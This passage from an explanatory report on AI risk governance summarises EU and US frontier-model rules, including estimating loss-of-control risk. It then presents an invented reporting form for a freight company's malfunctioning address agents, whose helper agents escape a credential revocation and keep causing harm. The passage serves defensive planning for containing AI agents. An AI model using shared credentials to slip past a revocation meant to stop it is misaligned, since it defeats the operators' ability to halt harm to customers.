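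Rules for AI developers focus on much larger harms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, the makers of the most capable models must estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks, including loss of control. They must also set in advance the level of risk they will accept, using measurable criteria and a safety margin.

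California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The known damage at Hugging Face in July 2026 was far smaller. New York's frontier AI law takes effect in January 2027.

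None of these rules would require the freight company to estimate the blast radius of its 120 agents, so it has to set its own limits and decide how to report against them.

### A form for reporting an estimate

The completed form below covers the address agent's failure from the earlier example. The limits, test results and costs (£30 for each wrong address and £5 for each delayed booking) are invented. We also assume that one wrong address in ten sends a parcel to the wrong person before staff correct the address.

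| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Question | The address agent and two helpers start writing wrong addresses at 09:00. A revocation at 10:00 misses the helpers. How much harm follows by 17:00? |
| Date of the map | 1 December 2026 |
| Reach | With the shared credential, all five other nodes on the map, including the carrier's booking system |
| Common exposures | Foundation model, package repository, customer database |
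| Harm by response time | 60 wrong addresses by 10:00, 220 by 14:00, 340 by 17:00 |
| Extra harm from the failed stop | 160 wrong addresses by 14:00, 280 by 17:00 |
| Harm from the intervention | 300 delayed bookings |
| Cost if staff find the helpers at 14:00 | £8,100 |
| Average cost in the worst 1 per cent of simulations | £11,700, because nobody finds the helpers before 17:00. The limit is £10,000: **not met** |
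| Irreversible harm | 22 to 34 parcels given to the wrong person, possibly including medicines. The ceiling for medicines is zero: **not met** |
| Evidence | Logs for the rate of errors; 100 injected faults; one rehearsal, in which the team took four hours to find the helpers; no real incidents |
| Left out | Recipients' own losses; errors that the carrier passes on; an attack that also hides the logs |
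| Decision | Give the helpers one-hour credentials that depend on the address agent's. Give the booking agents their own credential. Have a person check any medicine parcel whose address changed that day |
| Estimate after the changes | At most 100 wrong addresses, £3,000 and 10 parcels given to the wrong person; no delayed bookings. Medicines depend on the new check, which the company has not yet tested |
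| Owner and next review | Head of operations; 1 March 2027, or sooner if any agent on the map gains a tool or credential |
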